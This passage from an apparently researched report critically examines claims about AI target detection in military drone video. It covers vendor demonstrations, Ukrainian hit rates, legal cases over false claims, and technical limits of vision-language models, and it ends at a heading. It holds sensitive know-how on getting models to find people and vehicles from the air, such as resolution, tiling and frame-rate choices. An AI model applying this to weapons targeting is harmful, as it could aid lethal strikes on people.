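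Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more detail, describing a strike demonstration at −18 °C and, according to the February account, at the same range. Tom's Hardware treats it as separate from the January strike, so a buyer would have to ask which flights produced which figures. The drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a small closed-set detector, and looked for three types of vehicle: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Scaleout reports that processing took about 30 milliseconds and that position estimates were within 1 to 2 metres of the target.

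Neither the delay nor the position error measures how well the drone detects targets. At about 20 metres a second, the drone flies 60 centimetres during a 30-millisecond delay, which matters for steering. The position error covers only targets that the drone detected, since a missed vehicle has no estimated position. Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" and that detections dropped out during pursuit. It doesn't report how often this happened, how many false alarms the model raised or how many flights the team made.

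Scaleout's marketing contains even less. The brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) calls the product "Field validated" and "Not a prototype" and mentions live exercises with real drone feeds, but the passage gives no results. The company's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, advertises a model that "distinguishes multiple target types" but gives no error rate.

Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in the desert will not work well in a city. By the same reasoning, success in Swedish snow is weak evidence that a model will work in a Ukrainian town in summer. Hellander proposes retraining the model continually, with several new versions during a single day or operation. That may help, but each new version is untested, and results from the original test would no longer describe the software in use. A buyer would need a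 quick way to check every update.

Demonstrations in which people choose the targets show even less about detection. Auterion, a drone-software company, staged a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator directed three armed drones at three targets, and all three hit. Its founder, Lorenz Meier, concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete." The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Defense and Munitions reports that the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach.

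Auterion's three hits out of three are too few to establish a high hit rate. If each strike succeeds independently 37% of the time, the chance of three hits in a row is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. A system that missed nearly two times in three would therefore produce a perfect result in about one of every twenty three-strike demonstrations. To rule out a hit rate below 90% with the same confidence, Auterion would need 29 hits in a row, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that the company reports every attempt. A company that stages several demonstrations and releases only the best one can show a perfect record with a much weaker system.

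Some demonstrations come with a comparison that nobody outside the company can check. L3Harris (2025) announced that a test event had shown its cameras and Shield AI's tracking software detecting hostile drones faster and at longer range than "current systems", even when buildings or clouds partly blocked the view. The announcement does not identify those systems or give any distances, times or false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates matter because lowering the confidence threshold of almost any detector makes it report objects sooner, but also makes it report more things that aren't there.

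A demonstration in combat conditions is more persuasive, but it may test something other than detection. In 2024 Shield AI took its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine and first flew it at a test range against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 km behind the front line and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it located a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. CSIS, which spoke to the company, credits software that lets the drone navigate without GPS. Its account doesn't make clear whether software or a person watching the video spotted the battery. Shield AI's engineers also provided support in the field. Ukraine then ordered more than 200 of the company's drones, but it had good reason to value their range, endurance and resistance to jamming, however well any automatic detection worked.

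### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones are small attack drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises their success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS relies on several interviewees from different military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. They work in the field and were well placed to see results, but the companies sell the technology, and CSIS published no count of flights.

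The figures concern what Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation, which guides the drone through its final approach after the operator has confirmed the target. A person has already found and identified the tank, so the software only has to keep it in view and steer. A hit rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the software recognises 80% of tanks. A hit also doesn't require great precision. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, though not necessarily its weakest point.

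The size of the improvement depends on how skilled the pilots in the comparison are. The CSIS study also reports that highly skilled operators typically succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. A success rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. The software may still be very valuable to an army short of skilled pilots, and CSIS stresses that novices can learn to use it in a day or less. But if commanders gave the new drones to their best crews first, part of the improvement would be due to the crews' skill.

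The choice of denominator could change the result even more. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, jamming and other problems stop 60 before they lock on to a target, and 30 of the remaining 40 hit. The hit rate is 75% of drones that locked on, but 30% of drones launched. CSIS doesn't specify which total its interviewees meant. It reports that crews can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which suggests that the interviewees were thinking of whole missions. But those drone counts could be the same rough estimate in another form, since a success rate of about 12% means about eight drones per success.

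Stepanenko (2025) was much more sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. She found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. She cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said it worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Final guidance normally functioned on longer-range fixed-wing drones, he said, but crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, and the drones had trouble following moving targets.

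His account may be compatible with the CSIS figures. If most quadcopters fail before the software takes over, the hit rate after lock-on can be high even though few missions succeed. The two sources are harder to reconcile on recognition range. CSIS gives an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions, whereas the manufacturer said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Better cameras, larger targets or a looser meaning of "recognise" may account for some of the gap, but neither source provides test data that would explain the difference. The manufacturer is also only one person, describing his technology as it was in May 2025.

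How well AI handles decoys is also uncertain. The CSIS study's summary states that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but the same study later lists inflatable tanks and false artillery positions among the main problems for target recognition, because they confuse algorithms as well as operators. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One video can't establish a failure rate, but it shows an error that would be missing from footage of successful strikes, which militaries have more reason to publish.

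People also tend to credit AI with successes that have other causes. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones hidden in trucks. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that Ukrainian operators piloted the drones remotely, and that software trained on images of bombers took over if the signal lagged or failed. Winberg's *We have the technology* reports that some people on social media quickly attributed the success to AI, while the final count of destroyed aircraft remained in dispute. Nobody can calculate a hit rate for the software without that count and the number of drones that finished their flight autonomously. The task was also unusually easy for a detector, since bombers are large and Ukraine knew the aircraft model and the airfields in advance.

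### Labour saved and numbers fielded

The CSIS summary lists several uses of AI in Ukraine, including the analysis of drone footage, and ends with sound and text analysis, "where AI replaces 99 percent of human labor". The body of the study attributes that figure to Oleksiy Teplukhin, the founder of Griselda, who estimated how much work his company's software saves in processing text and intercepted conversations. His estimate does not cover finding vehicles in video, though a hurried reader could easily apply it to drone footage.

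Even a measured time saving can mislead if it ignores the work that the software creates. Suppose an analyst used to watch all ten hours of a video. The new system raises 150 alerts on the same footage, and each takes two minutes to check, so the analyst now works for five hours. A supplier who counted only viewing time could claim to have eliminated all ten hours, when the real saving is five. Neither figure includes the vehicles that the system missed but the analyst would have seen. A fair trial would give both methods the same footage and compare vehicles found as well as hours worked.

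Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO models, advertises that Scaleout cut the time needed to update a model from "weeks to hours". Faster updates are useful if the updated model is better. But field staff who aren't data specialists label the new images, and poor labels could make the model worse. The buyer therefore needs the model's scores before and after each update, on footage kept out of training.

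Delivery figures are the easiest claims to verify, but they are the least related to performance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS. That was about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Drones can also be deployed before their software is finished. The German-founded company Quantum Systems had more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones deployed in Ukraine while it was still developing their target-recognition software. A statement that 500 drones "with AI target recognition" are at the front could therefore be accurate about the product line even if the deployed aircraft lack the feature.

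Sales and user counts are some evidence that a detector works. Soldiers who depend on a tool will often abandon it if it fails, and repeat orders from a unit with a choice of products are a good sign. But forces also buy in a hurry, under political pressure or for features other than detection, and soldiers may not find out about the vehicles a detector missed.

### Whether the technology is mature

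In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that the evidence is already sufficient. She writes, "The technology is mature. The problem is not innovation. It is adoption." The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, published the paper, though a disclaimer describes it as her personal work. The paper's graphics come from Vantor, which sells satellite imagery and analysis.

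Pierson's best argument is that sensors now produce more imagery than any workforce can examine, so without software, often nobody would look at it. A detector that finds only 60% of the vehicles in unwatched video still finds many that the force would otherwise have missed. She adds that institutions hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, who also make mistakes. She points to Maven, to US Army exercises in which automated detection shortened the targeting process and reduced the staff required, and to widespread use by China and Israel. She attributes the advantage in China's case to persistence and scale, and does not claim that the systems classify every ship correctly.

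These examples show that armed forces find detection software worth using. Pierson gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of them. She refers to models that outperform people but names no test in which they did so. She also claims that newer models can generalise across sensors and environments with fewer labels, citing an online essay and a Pentagon strategy document, neither of which is a test of drone video.

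Her recommendation also goes further than the argument about unwatched imagery. She wants automated detection to become the default, with manual scanning reserved for cases that analysts can justify. The change risks little for video that nobody watches, but it could reduce the number of vehicles found in video that analysts do watch, if they are better than the model. The force might never notice, because nobody would be looking for what the model missed. A unit adopting her policy could guard against this by having people regularly review a random sample of video in which the software reported nothing.

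Pierson acknowledges that maturity depends on the task. In a footnote she writes that an analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Labelled images for that finer distinction are hard to obtain and keep current, and models trained on a fixed collection can quickly become obsolete. She also urges the government to build shared facilities for labelling, retraining and validation, with plenty of images that contain no target. The proposal is sensible, and it implies that she thinks the present facilities are inadequate. A buyer can accept that software is ready to flag changes at a known airfield and still demand proof that it can find a pickup truck in night video from a particular drone.

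### When a detection claim proves false

US regulators have acted against false detection claims in civilian markets. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects at school entrances. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker used to stab a student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Any detector faces this tradeoff between misses and false alarms, which Evolv's advertising had largely hidden from its customers. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. Evolv paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

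A week later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold facial-recognition software. The company had claimed that its software was free of racial and gender bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its claims about bias and accuracy. The resulting order requires the company to back any future claims of this kind with reliable testing. The FTC relied heavily on the lack of evidence, which is much easier to establish than a product's true error rate.

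There appears to be no comparable FTC case against a supplier of military detection software. Defence ministries are expected to protect themselves by testing products and by using contracts that let them reject a product or withhold payment. In the US, the main law against cheating the government is the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for government money. Damages can be up to three times the government's losses, and insiders can sue on its behalf. But a court needs a statement specific enough to be proved false, such as a contractual promise of 90% recall on a defined set of footage, rather than a phrase like "field validated".

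Secrecy can also prevent a court from testing a vendor's claims. In 1996 Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at the defence contractor TRW, sued the company under the False Claims Act, alleging that it had overstated how well its missile-defence software could distinguish warheads from decoys, a recognition problem much like those in drone video. The Justice Department declined to join her case, and a court later dismissed it after the government invoked the state-secrets privilege, so no court ruled on whether the software worked.

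The complaint about Gemini relies instead on securities law, which protects investors. The alleged falsehood is Google's statement about what it would allow its AI to do. The SEC could uphold the complaint in full without determining how many soldiers or armoured vehicles Gemini missed.

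## How vision-language models find objects, and what they lose in aerial video

A vision-language model can miss a soldier in drone video because it doesn't recognise soldiers from above, or because the soldier was lost from the video before the model received it. Online services shrink large frames and skip most of the frames in a video, often without telling the user. More training may fix the first problem, but it can't help a model find a soldier who has been shrunk to less than a pixel. To tell which problem caused a miss, a tester needs to know how each kind of model works and how the video is processed before the model receives it.

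### How each kind of model produces a box

All these models first convert the picture into features, which are lists of numbers describing what each part of the image looks like. A closed-set detector then calculates a score for every class on its list at many positions in the image, together with the edges of a box. With Project Maven's original 38 classes, that would mean 38 scores at each position. People named one of these outputs "car", but the detector doesn't process words and learns what counts as a car entirely from the labelled boxes used in training. If those boxes came from drone video, it has learned what car roofs look like.

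An open-vocabulary detector compares the picture with text instead. It converts the words of the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that training has made similar to the features of matching images. *DroneFINE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grounding DINO calculates the similarity between every image location and every prompt word, keeps each location's best score, and ranks the locations. Only a fixed number of top-ranked locations go on to the stage that draws boxes. If a bicycle's location ranks too low, the bicycle gets no box, and lowering the confidence threshold afterwards won't add one.

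The detector learned what a car looks like mostly from ground-level photographs, where objects are large and in the foreground. Wu and colleagues found that one version of Grounding DINO labelled dumpsters as cars, even after they had trained its box-drawing stages on drone images. They explain that small, crowded objects seen from above lose their texture and become sparse clusters of pixels, hard to tell from noise. Backgrounds stay much more recognisable from above, so the researchers gave the model 20 background words, such as "road" and "building", and lowered the ranking of locations that matched them. This raised mAP50 on the VisDrone drone images by about one point.

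A multimodal chat model cuts the image into square patches and turns them into tokens. *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that most such models project image features into the same numerical space as words, so that the language model can process both together. The model then writes its answer, including box coordinates, one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and the answer so far. Unlike a detector, the model doesn't score every position in the frame, and its list can end before it covers every object.

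### How many pixels reach the model

A camera that points straight down covers a strip of ground whose width depends on its height and angle of view:

ground width = 2 × height × tan(angle of view ÷ 2)

At 500 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers a width of 577 metres (2 × 500 × tan 30°). In a frame 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel covers 15 centimetres, so a car 4.5 metres long is 30 pixels long and a person half a metre across is about 3 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame to 1,024 pixels leaves the car 8 pixels long and the person 0.9 pixels wide. Each new pixel averages about 14 old ones, so the person blends with the surrounding ground and may be spread over up to four new pixels.

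At a height of 100 metres, the same camera covers ground 115 metres wide, and each pixel covers 3 centimetres. The table gives sizes in pixels at both heights. It includes the two widths to which Claude models shrink a 3,840 by 2,160 frame, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a 2026 guide for software developers.

| Frame width | Car from 500 m | Person from 500 m | Car from 100 m | Person from 100 m |
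|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,840 (original) | 30 | 3.3 | 150 | 17 |
| 2,576 (Claude 4.7 and later) | 20 | 2.2 | 100 | 11 |
| 1,456 (other Claude models) | 11 | 1.3 | 57 | 6.3 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.9 | 40 | 4.4 |

A car filmed from 100 metres is easy to find at every width in the table, but a person filmed from 500 metres is barely visible even in the original image. A supplier's demonstration at low height therefore shows very little about how well the product finds people when it is used at five times that height.

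Zooming in restores detail but reduces coverage. With a 10-degree view from 500 metres, the frame is only 87 metres wide and the car is almost 200 pixels long, but each frame shows about a fortieth of the area. These calculations also assume a sharp picture. Blur and compression remove detail without changing the number of pixels, and Anthropic warns that repeated compression can harm a model's performance. Drone video is usually compressed for the radio link, and software that saves its frames as JPEGs compresses them again.

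### From patches to coordinates

Claude's patches are 28 pixels square. When a recent Claude model shrinks the 500-metre frame to 2,576 pixels, each patch covers about 6 metres by 6 metres of ground, so a whole car can fit inside it. In the older models, a patch covers 11 metres by 11 metres, enough for eight cars parked in two rows. One token is a long list of numbers and can describe more than one car, but the model then has to recover eight separate positions from it.

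Gemini's video settings are much coarser. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 70 tokens per video frame by default for Gemini 3 and 4, and 280 at the high setting. Spread evenly over the 500-metre frame, that is one token for every 52 by 52 metres of ground by default, and one for every 26 by 26 at the high setting. These are averages, since a token can also carry information about its surroundings. A still image gets 1,120 tokens by default, 16 times as many as the same picture in a video, so a tester who tries Gemini on screenshots may get much better results than an analyst who uploads the recording. Google recommends the high setting for video with dense text or small details, which includes most drone footage, but users have to select it.

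The coordinates can also lose precision. Gemini gives each box as four whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 1,000, according to Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection*. In a frame 577 metres across, one step is 58 centimetres, more than the width of a person. Even if the model located a person perfectly, the left and right edges would round to the same number about one time in seven, leaving the box with no width. With the camera 100 metres away, a step is less than 12 centimetres and the problem mostly disappears.

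Claude instead reports positions in pixels of the shrunken image, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains, so software has to scale them back up. In the 2,576-pixel version of the example frame, a vehicle in the centre has a horizontal position of 1,288. Software that treated this as a position in the original frame would put the vehicle 632 pixels too far left, an error of 95 metres on the ground. A tester would then record a miss and a false alarm for a vehicle that the model had found. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, which makes the mistake visible. Drawing the converted boxes on a few original frames also reveals it quickly.

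### Cutting the frame into tiles

Software can avoid shrinking the frame by cutting it into tiles and running the model on each. Twelve overlapping tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels cover a 3,840 by 2,160 frame, and the car keeps its 30 pixels. The amount of computation rises roughly with the number of tiles. For a recent Claude model, four quarter-frames of 1,920 by 1,080 use 10,764 image tokens, against 4,784 for the single shrunken frame. The older models would shrink those quarters too, so they need eight smaller tiles, which use seven times as many tokens as one shrunken frame.

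Tiling also creates errors at the edges. A car on a tile boundary can get a box in each tile and be counted twice. If the tiles overlap by more than the car's length, at least one tile shows the whole car, but the next may still show the last third of it. If the model boxes that third as well, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.33. Software that merges boxes only above an IoU of 0.5 will keep both, which makes one hit and one false alarm. A lower threshold removes more duplicates but may also delete real vehicles, since the upright boxes around diagonally parked cars overlap even when the cars don't.

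The overlap between tiles has to suit the drone's height. With twelve tiles, neighbours in the same row share about 85 pixels. That is 13 metres of ground from 500 metres up but less than 3 metres from 100 metres up, so the same layout would cut cars in two on a low flight. At 100 metres, each tile covers only 31 metres, so a large aircraft may not fit in any one tile. Small tiles also leave out surroundings, such as a road or runway, that help to identify an object.

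Splitting a frame into more tiles creates more chances for a false alarm. If a model reports a nonexistent vehicle in 1% of empty tiles, and errors in different tiles are independent, it will report at least one in about 11% of empty frames split into twelve tiles. A supplier's false-alarm rate per image is therefore hard to interpret unless the buyer knows whether "image" means a tile or a frame.

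### Skipped frames and late answers

Google's *Video understanding* says that Gemini processes one frame per second of video by default, and warns that this may lose detail in fast action. If a drone records 30 frames a second, the model never receives 29 of them. A motorcycle crossing a 6-metre gap between two buildings at 50 km/h is in view for a little over 0.4 seconds, so it has roughly a four in ten chance of appearing in a sampled frame at all. The low frame rate also makes vehicles harder to follow. A car at the same speed moves about half a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, but 14 metres at one frame a second. In a line of similar cars, the model may be unable to tell which is which from one frame to the next.

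Users can raise the frame rate, but this fills the model's context window, the amount of data it can take in at once, sooner. At ten frames a second and 70 tokens per frame, the frames alone would fill a million-token window in about 24 minutes. At the default frame rate, Google limits video to three hours at low resolution or one hour at high. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists shorter limits for its own service, about 45 minutes with sound and an hour without. A ten-hour flight would need ten one-hour requests, and a vehicle in view at one of the cuts could be counted twice.

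Claude's image service doesn't accept video files, so the supplier's own software has to select the frames. Anthropic allows up to 600 images per request on most models, enough for ten minutes of video at one frame a second. For requests with more than 20 images, it advises keeping each image within 3,000 pixels on either side, so the supplier would have to shrink the 3,840-pixel frames or send them in smaller batches. At Anthropic's listed price for Claude Opus 5.5, a thousand 3,840 by 2,160 frames cost about $19. An hour of drone video would cost about $69 at one frame a second and more than $2,000 at 30, before any charge for the answers. A buyer should ask which frame rate a quoted price assumes.

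Some recent Gemini models have an "agentic" mode that lets them choose which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate. Google advertises up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos. These two figures come from different benchmarks, and the benchmark with the largest token saving had the smallest gain in accuracy, as PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* points out.

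The mode suits a question about a lecture, where a transcript can lead the model to the right minute. Drone video rarely has useful sound, and an analyst looking for an unexpected vehicle can't tell the model which minute to check. If the model reports no vehicles, it may have examined the whole flight, or it may have skipped the part that shows one. The log shows that the model loaded something, but the sample in Google's guide doesn't list which seconds. Google recommends the ordinary mode when every frame matters.

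Delay matters most for live use. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres before it arrives, which could take the car across the whole frame of a camera 100 metres up. Closed-set detectors can be very fast. The small YOLO model aboard Scaleout's drone took about 30 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues measured about three frames a second for Grounding DINO on one older graphics card, an Nvidia 2080 Ti. At that speed twelve tiles would take nearly four seconds, though newer hardware would be quicker. A chat model has to write out every box, so it takes longer on a crowded car park than on an empty road. Testers should time the system on crowded frames and over the network the unit will use.

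### Invented objects, wrong counts and refusals

A chat model can describe an object that isn't in the picture. Its language component has learned which words tend to occur together, and when the image tokens hold little information about a tiny object, the model may answer from those word patterns instead. After writing "a military convoy with", it may continue with "armoured vehicles" although the frame shows only blurred trucks. Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate or make mistakes with images that are low in quality, rotated or smaller than 200 pixels. Drone frames are often low in quality, and they have no natural "up" when the camera points straight down. An analyst might also crop tightly around a suspicious object to help the model, which can produce an image under 200 pixels.

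Counts are unreliable for similar reasons. Anthropic describes Claude's counts as approximate, especially with large numbers of small objects. In *Gemini bounding boxes* (2025), a developer's blog post, Gemini marked one cake in a photograph where human labellers had marked four, although the prompt told it to find as many objects as possible. Some such differences arise because labellers disagree about what counts as one object, such as whether to count a truck and its trailer separately.

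The prompt can also limit the count. A sample prompt in an earlier copy of Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* included the instruction "Limit to 25 objects". A developer who copied that line would cap recall at 42% on an image of a car park with 60 vehicles. A limit on answer length can also lower the count by cutting off a long list. A tester can look for both limits by checking whether the number of boxes levels off as scenes become more crowded.

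Unlike detectors, chat models sometimes refuse to answer. Claude, for example, won't name people in images. A model's safety rules may also lead it to decline questions about soldiers or weapons while answering the same questions about "people" and "vehicles". A frame the model refuses to analyze has not been searched, so a tester should count the objects in it as misses and report the refusal rate separately. Military customers may get different rules from the public, so refusal rates measured on the public version may not apply to them.

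### When the question contains the answer

An experiment with satellite images shows how much the wording of a question can change a result. For *MilChat* (2025), later published in a journal as *SAMChat* (2026), Köksal and Alatan collected 318 images of surface-to-air missile sites, which a military imagery expert checked. They gave the images to Qwen2-VL 72B, a chat model from 2024, and varied the question.

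| Question | Sites recognised, of 318 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open request to explain the image | 101 | 32% |
| Multiple choice, with "Military" as an option | 219 | 69% |
| "Is this a military area?" | 245 | 77% |

To answer the open request, the model has to work out what is there, while the yes/no question already contains a possible answer that the model only has to confirm. Köksal and Alatan conclude that open questions show more accurately what a model can describe unaided.

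The 77% isn't evidence of better detection, because all 318 images in the comparison showed military sites. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In a separate test with open requests, the same model used a military term for only one of 100 civilian scenes, but the paper gives no such figure for the yes/no question. Without it, readers can't tell which question is more useful. In a set of 10,000 images, with ten showing missile sites and the rest civilian scenes, the model would find about three sites with the open request and raise about 100 false alarms. If the yes/no question led it to flag 20% of civilian scenes (an invented figure), it would find about eight sites and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

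The scoring may also explain part of the gap. An open answer counted as correct only if it contained a word such as "military", "missile" or "silo", so an accurate description of circular launch pads and a radar could have been marked wrong. Missile sites are also far larger than vehicles, so the percentages don't apply to drone video. Leading questions probably affect answers about drone video too, because the effect doesn't depend on using satellite images.

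An analyst who suspects an ambush will naturally ask "Is there a tank behind the wall?" rather than "What is behind the wall?" Testers should use the questions analysts actually type, on frames with and without the object. They can also ask about something they know is absent. If a model confirms a tank in an empty yard, then a tractor in the same yard, its answers are mostly following the prompt.

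More detail in a prompt can still help. Guo and colleagues found that a short prompt such as "bus" can be ambiguous in a crowded drone image, where many objects look alike. Their system uses other software to examine the image and add colours, positions and relationships to the prompt, and they report that it improved every model they tested. This is useful for locating a particular bus that is known to be there. But the other software can also be wrong, and a prompt that places a white bus in the upper right corner already contains part of the answer, so a fair test scores the whole system, including whatever writes the prompt.

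### The same frame on another day

A chat model can give different answers about the same frame because many services pick each token partly at random from the likely ones. If one answer starts with "two trucks" and another with "three", the lists of boxes that follow will differ. Developers can often reduce this randomness, but small numerical differences between runs can still change an answer. A closed-set detector with fixed settings normally gives nearly the same boxes each time.

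This variation lets a supplier inflate its results, even unintentionally, by running a test several times and publishing the best one. Combining runs is legitimate if the customer's system does the same, but it increases false alarms as well as detections. If a model finds a truck in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of three runs will find it 97% of the time, but a false alarm that appears in 10% of runs will appear in at least one of three 27% of the time. A tester should run every frame several times with the settings the unit will use, and report the average and the range.

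Larger changes come with new versions of a model, which a supplier can install without changing the name of its product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the image limit to 2,576 pixels. This enlarged the car in the example frame, filmed from 500 metres, from 11 pixels to 20 without any change to the drone. Anthropic also warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because the new one followed instructions more literally. For example, a prompt asking for "cars and trucks" might stop producing boxes for buses.

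Google has also changed how many tokens Gemini uses for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro used about 258 tokens for each second of video in mid-2024, while Gemini 3 and 4 use about 70 per frame by default. The newer models may extract more from each token, so they don't necessarily find fewer vehicles, but results from the old version are no longer a reliable guide to their performance. Testers should record the exact model version, prompt and image settings with every result. After any change, they can rerun a fixed set of labelled frames, including empty ones.

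## What published tests of general-purpose models on aerial images found

Models trained on everyday photographs score poorly on aerial images in published tests, including a test on real military footage. Further training on drone images helps a great deal when the test images come from the same source as the training images, but much less otherwise. The tests measure different things, and some check only whether a model can name an object that someone has already drawn a box around. Most of the chat models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so by late 2026 their results are mostly out of date.

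### Military vehicles in France and Norway

Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on footage that no public model can have been trained on, because only members of a European defence research project have access to it. The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, and civilian cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them.

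The researchers compared eight model families. Seven are closed-set detectors: five generations of YOLO, plus RT-DETR and D-FINE, which use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chat models. The eighth, YOLO-World, is an open-vocabulary detector. They tested each model as downloaded and after fine-tuning on VisDrone, whose drone images show civilian traffic and pedestrians in Chinese cities. The table gives mAP50 in per cent for the best sizes of each model, before and after fine-tuning.

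| Model and size | All frames | From the air | From the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 L | 23.6 → 17.9 | 15.4 → 18.5 | 22.6 → 13.1 |
| YOLOv8 L | 22.7 → 19.0 | 13.4 → 18.4 | 22.8 → 14.7 |
| YOLOv8 X | 24.1 → 18.6 | 13.6 → 16.5 | 25.3 → 14.7 |
| YOLOv9 C | 22.7 → 18.7 | 13.6 → 19.1 | 23.1 → 14.3 |
| YOLOv10 X | 22.3 → 19.2 | 13.5 → 18.8 | 22.3 → 12.9 |
| YOLO11 X | 24.5 → 16.9 | 13.3 → 18.8 | 26.7 → 10.6 |
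| YOLO-World X | 27.1 → 20.6 | 15.8 → 19.2 | 28.3 → 14.6 |
| RT-DETR R50 | 27.1 → 26.7 | 17.5 → 27.1 | 26.9 → 18.9 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 29.3 → 27.3 | 18.7 → 25.8 | 29.7 → 21.9 |
| D-FINE M | 26.2 → 25.7 | 16.9 → 23.4 | 26.2 → 19.9 |

Fine-tuning on VisDrone raised every model's score on frames shot from the air by 3 to 10 points and lowered every score on frames shot from the ground by 6 to 16 points. Four fifths of the frames were shot from the ground, so every model's overall score fell. A buyer who saw only the overall scores would conclude that training on drone images makes a detector worse, even though it improves detection in aerial footage.

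Training on images and text together gave YOLO-World no clear advantage on aerial images. As downloaded, it scored 15.8%, lower than both transformer detectors and only slightly higher than YOLOv5, a closed-set model from 2020.

Object size affected the scores much more than the choice of model did. The next table gives the stricter mAP50:95, again before and after fine-tuning. Small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 by 96.

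| Model and size | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 L | 13.1 → 9.5 | 3.2 → 4.9 | 33.8 → 23.7 | 58.9 → 24.0 |
| YOLOv8 L | 13.4 → 10.7 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 23.7 → 19.4 | 50.4 → 22.6 |
| YOLOv8 X | 14.1 → 10.8 | 6.4 → 6.5 | 23.8 → 19.6 | 52.9 → 22.3 |
| YOLOv9 C | 13.4 → 10.4 | 6.2 → 6.7 | 22.6 → 18.8 | 50.4 → 22.6 |
| YOLOv10 X | 13.4 → 10.6 | 5.8 → 6.7 | 23.7 → 18.8 | 50.9 → 23.0 |
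| YOLO11 X | 14.8 → 9.1 | 7.4 → 6.1 | 24.2 → 15.9 | 53.4 → 16.1 |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8 → 11.4 | 7.9 → 6.7 | 25.4 → 19.9 | 55.2 → 33.0 |
| RT-DETR R101 | 15.9 → 13.5 | 7.7 → 8.1 | 25.0 → 19.8 | 54.9 → 39.7 |
| D-FINE M | 13.8 → 12.1 | 6.6 → 6.6 | 23.2 → 19.8 | 50.9 → 36.1 |

As downloaded, every model scored at least 50% on large objects and less than 8% on small ones. Fine-tuning added at most 1.7 points on small objects and took 15 to 37 points off the score for large ones. For small objects filmed from the air, the case closest to surveillance from height, no model reached 10% with or without fine-tuning. (The paper's text names YOLO-World as the best model on medium-sized objects, while its table gives YOLOv5 a score eight points higher. One of the two must be wrong, so the 33.8% for YOLOv5 is best ignored.)

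Several features of the test limit how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The models received images of 640 by 640 pixels. If the original frame was 1,920 pixels wide, a car 22 pixels long would shrink to about 7, so splitting frames into tiles or using larger input images might have raised the scores. All the aerial footage comes from 13 videos shot at one site in France, and all the ground footage comes from Norway, much of it in snow. The difference between aerial and ground scores may therefore partly reflect the different locations. With so few aerial videos, a difference of a point or two between models could easily be due to chance.

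The merged "vehicle" class was also very broad. For models tested as downloaded, it included bicycles, trains, boats and aeroplanes, so a box around a tank counted as a correct detection even if the model labelled it a boat.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results show that civilian models and civilian drone images were not enough, but they did not train any model on military images, so they did not measure how much such training would help. The project that funded them exists to build a military image database. This gives them an interest in concluding that military images are needed, but also the best data for measuring how much those images help.

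### Eighty class names at once

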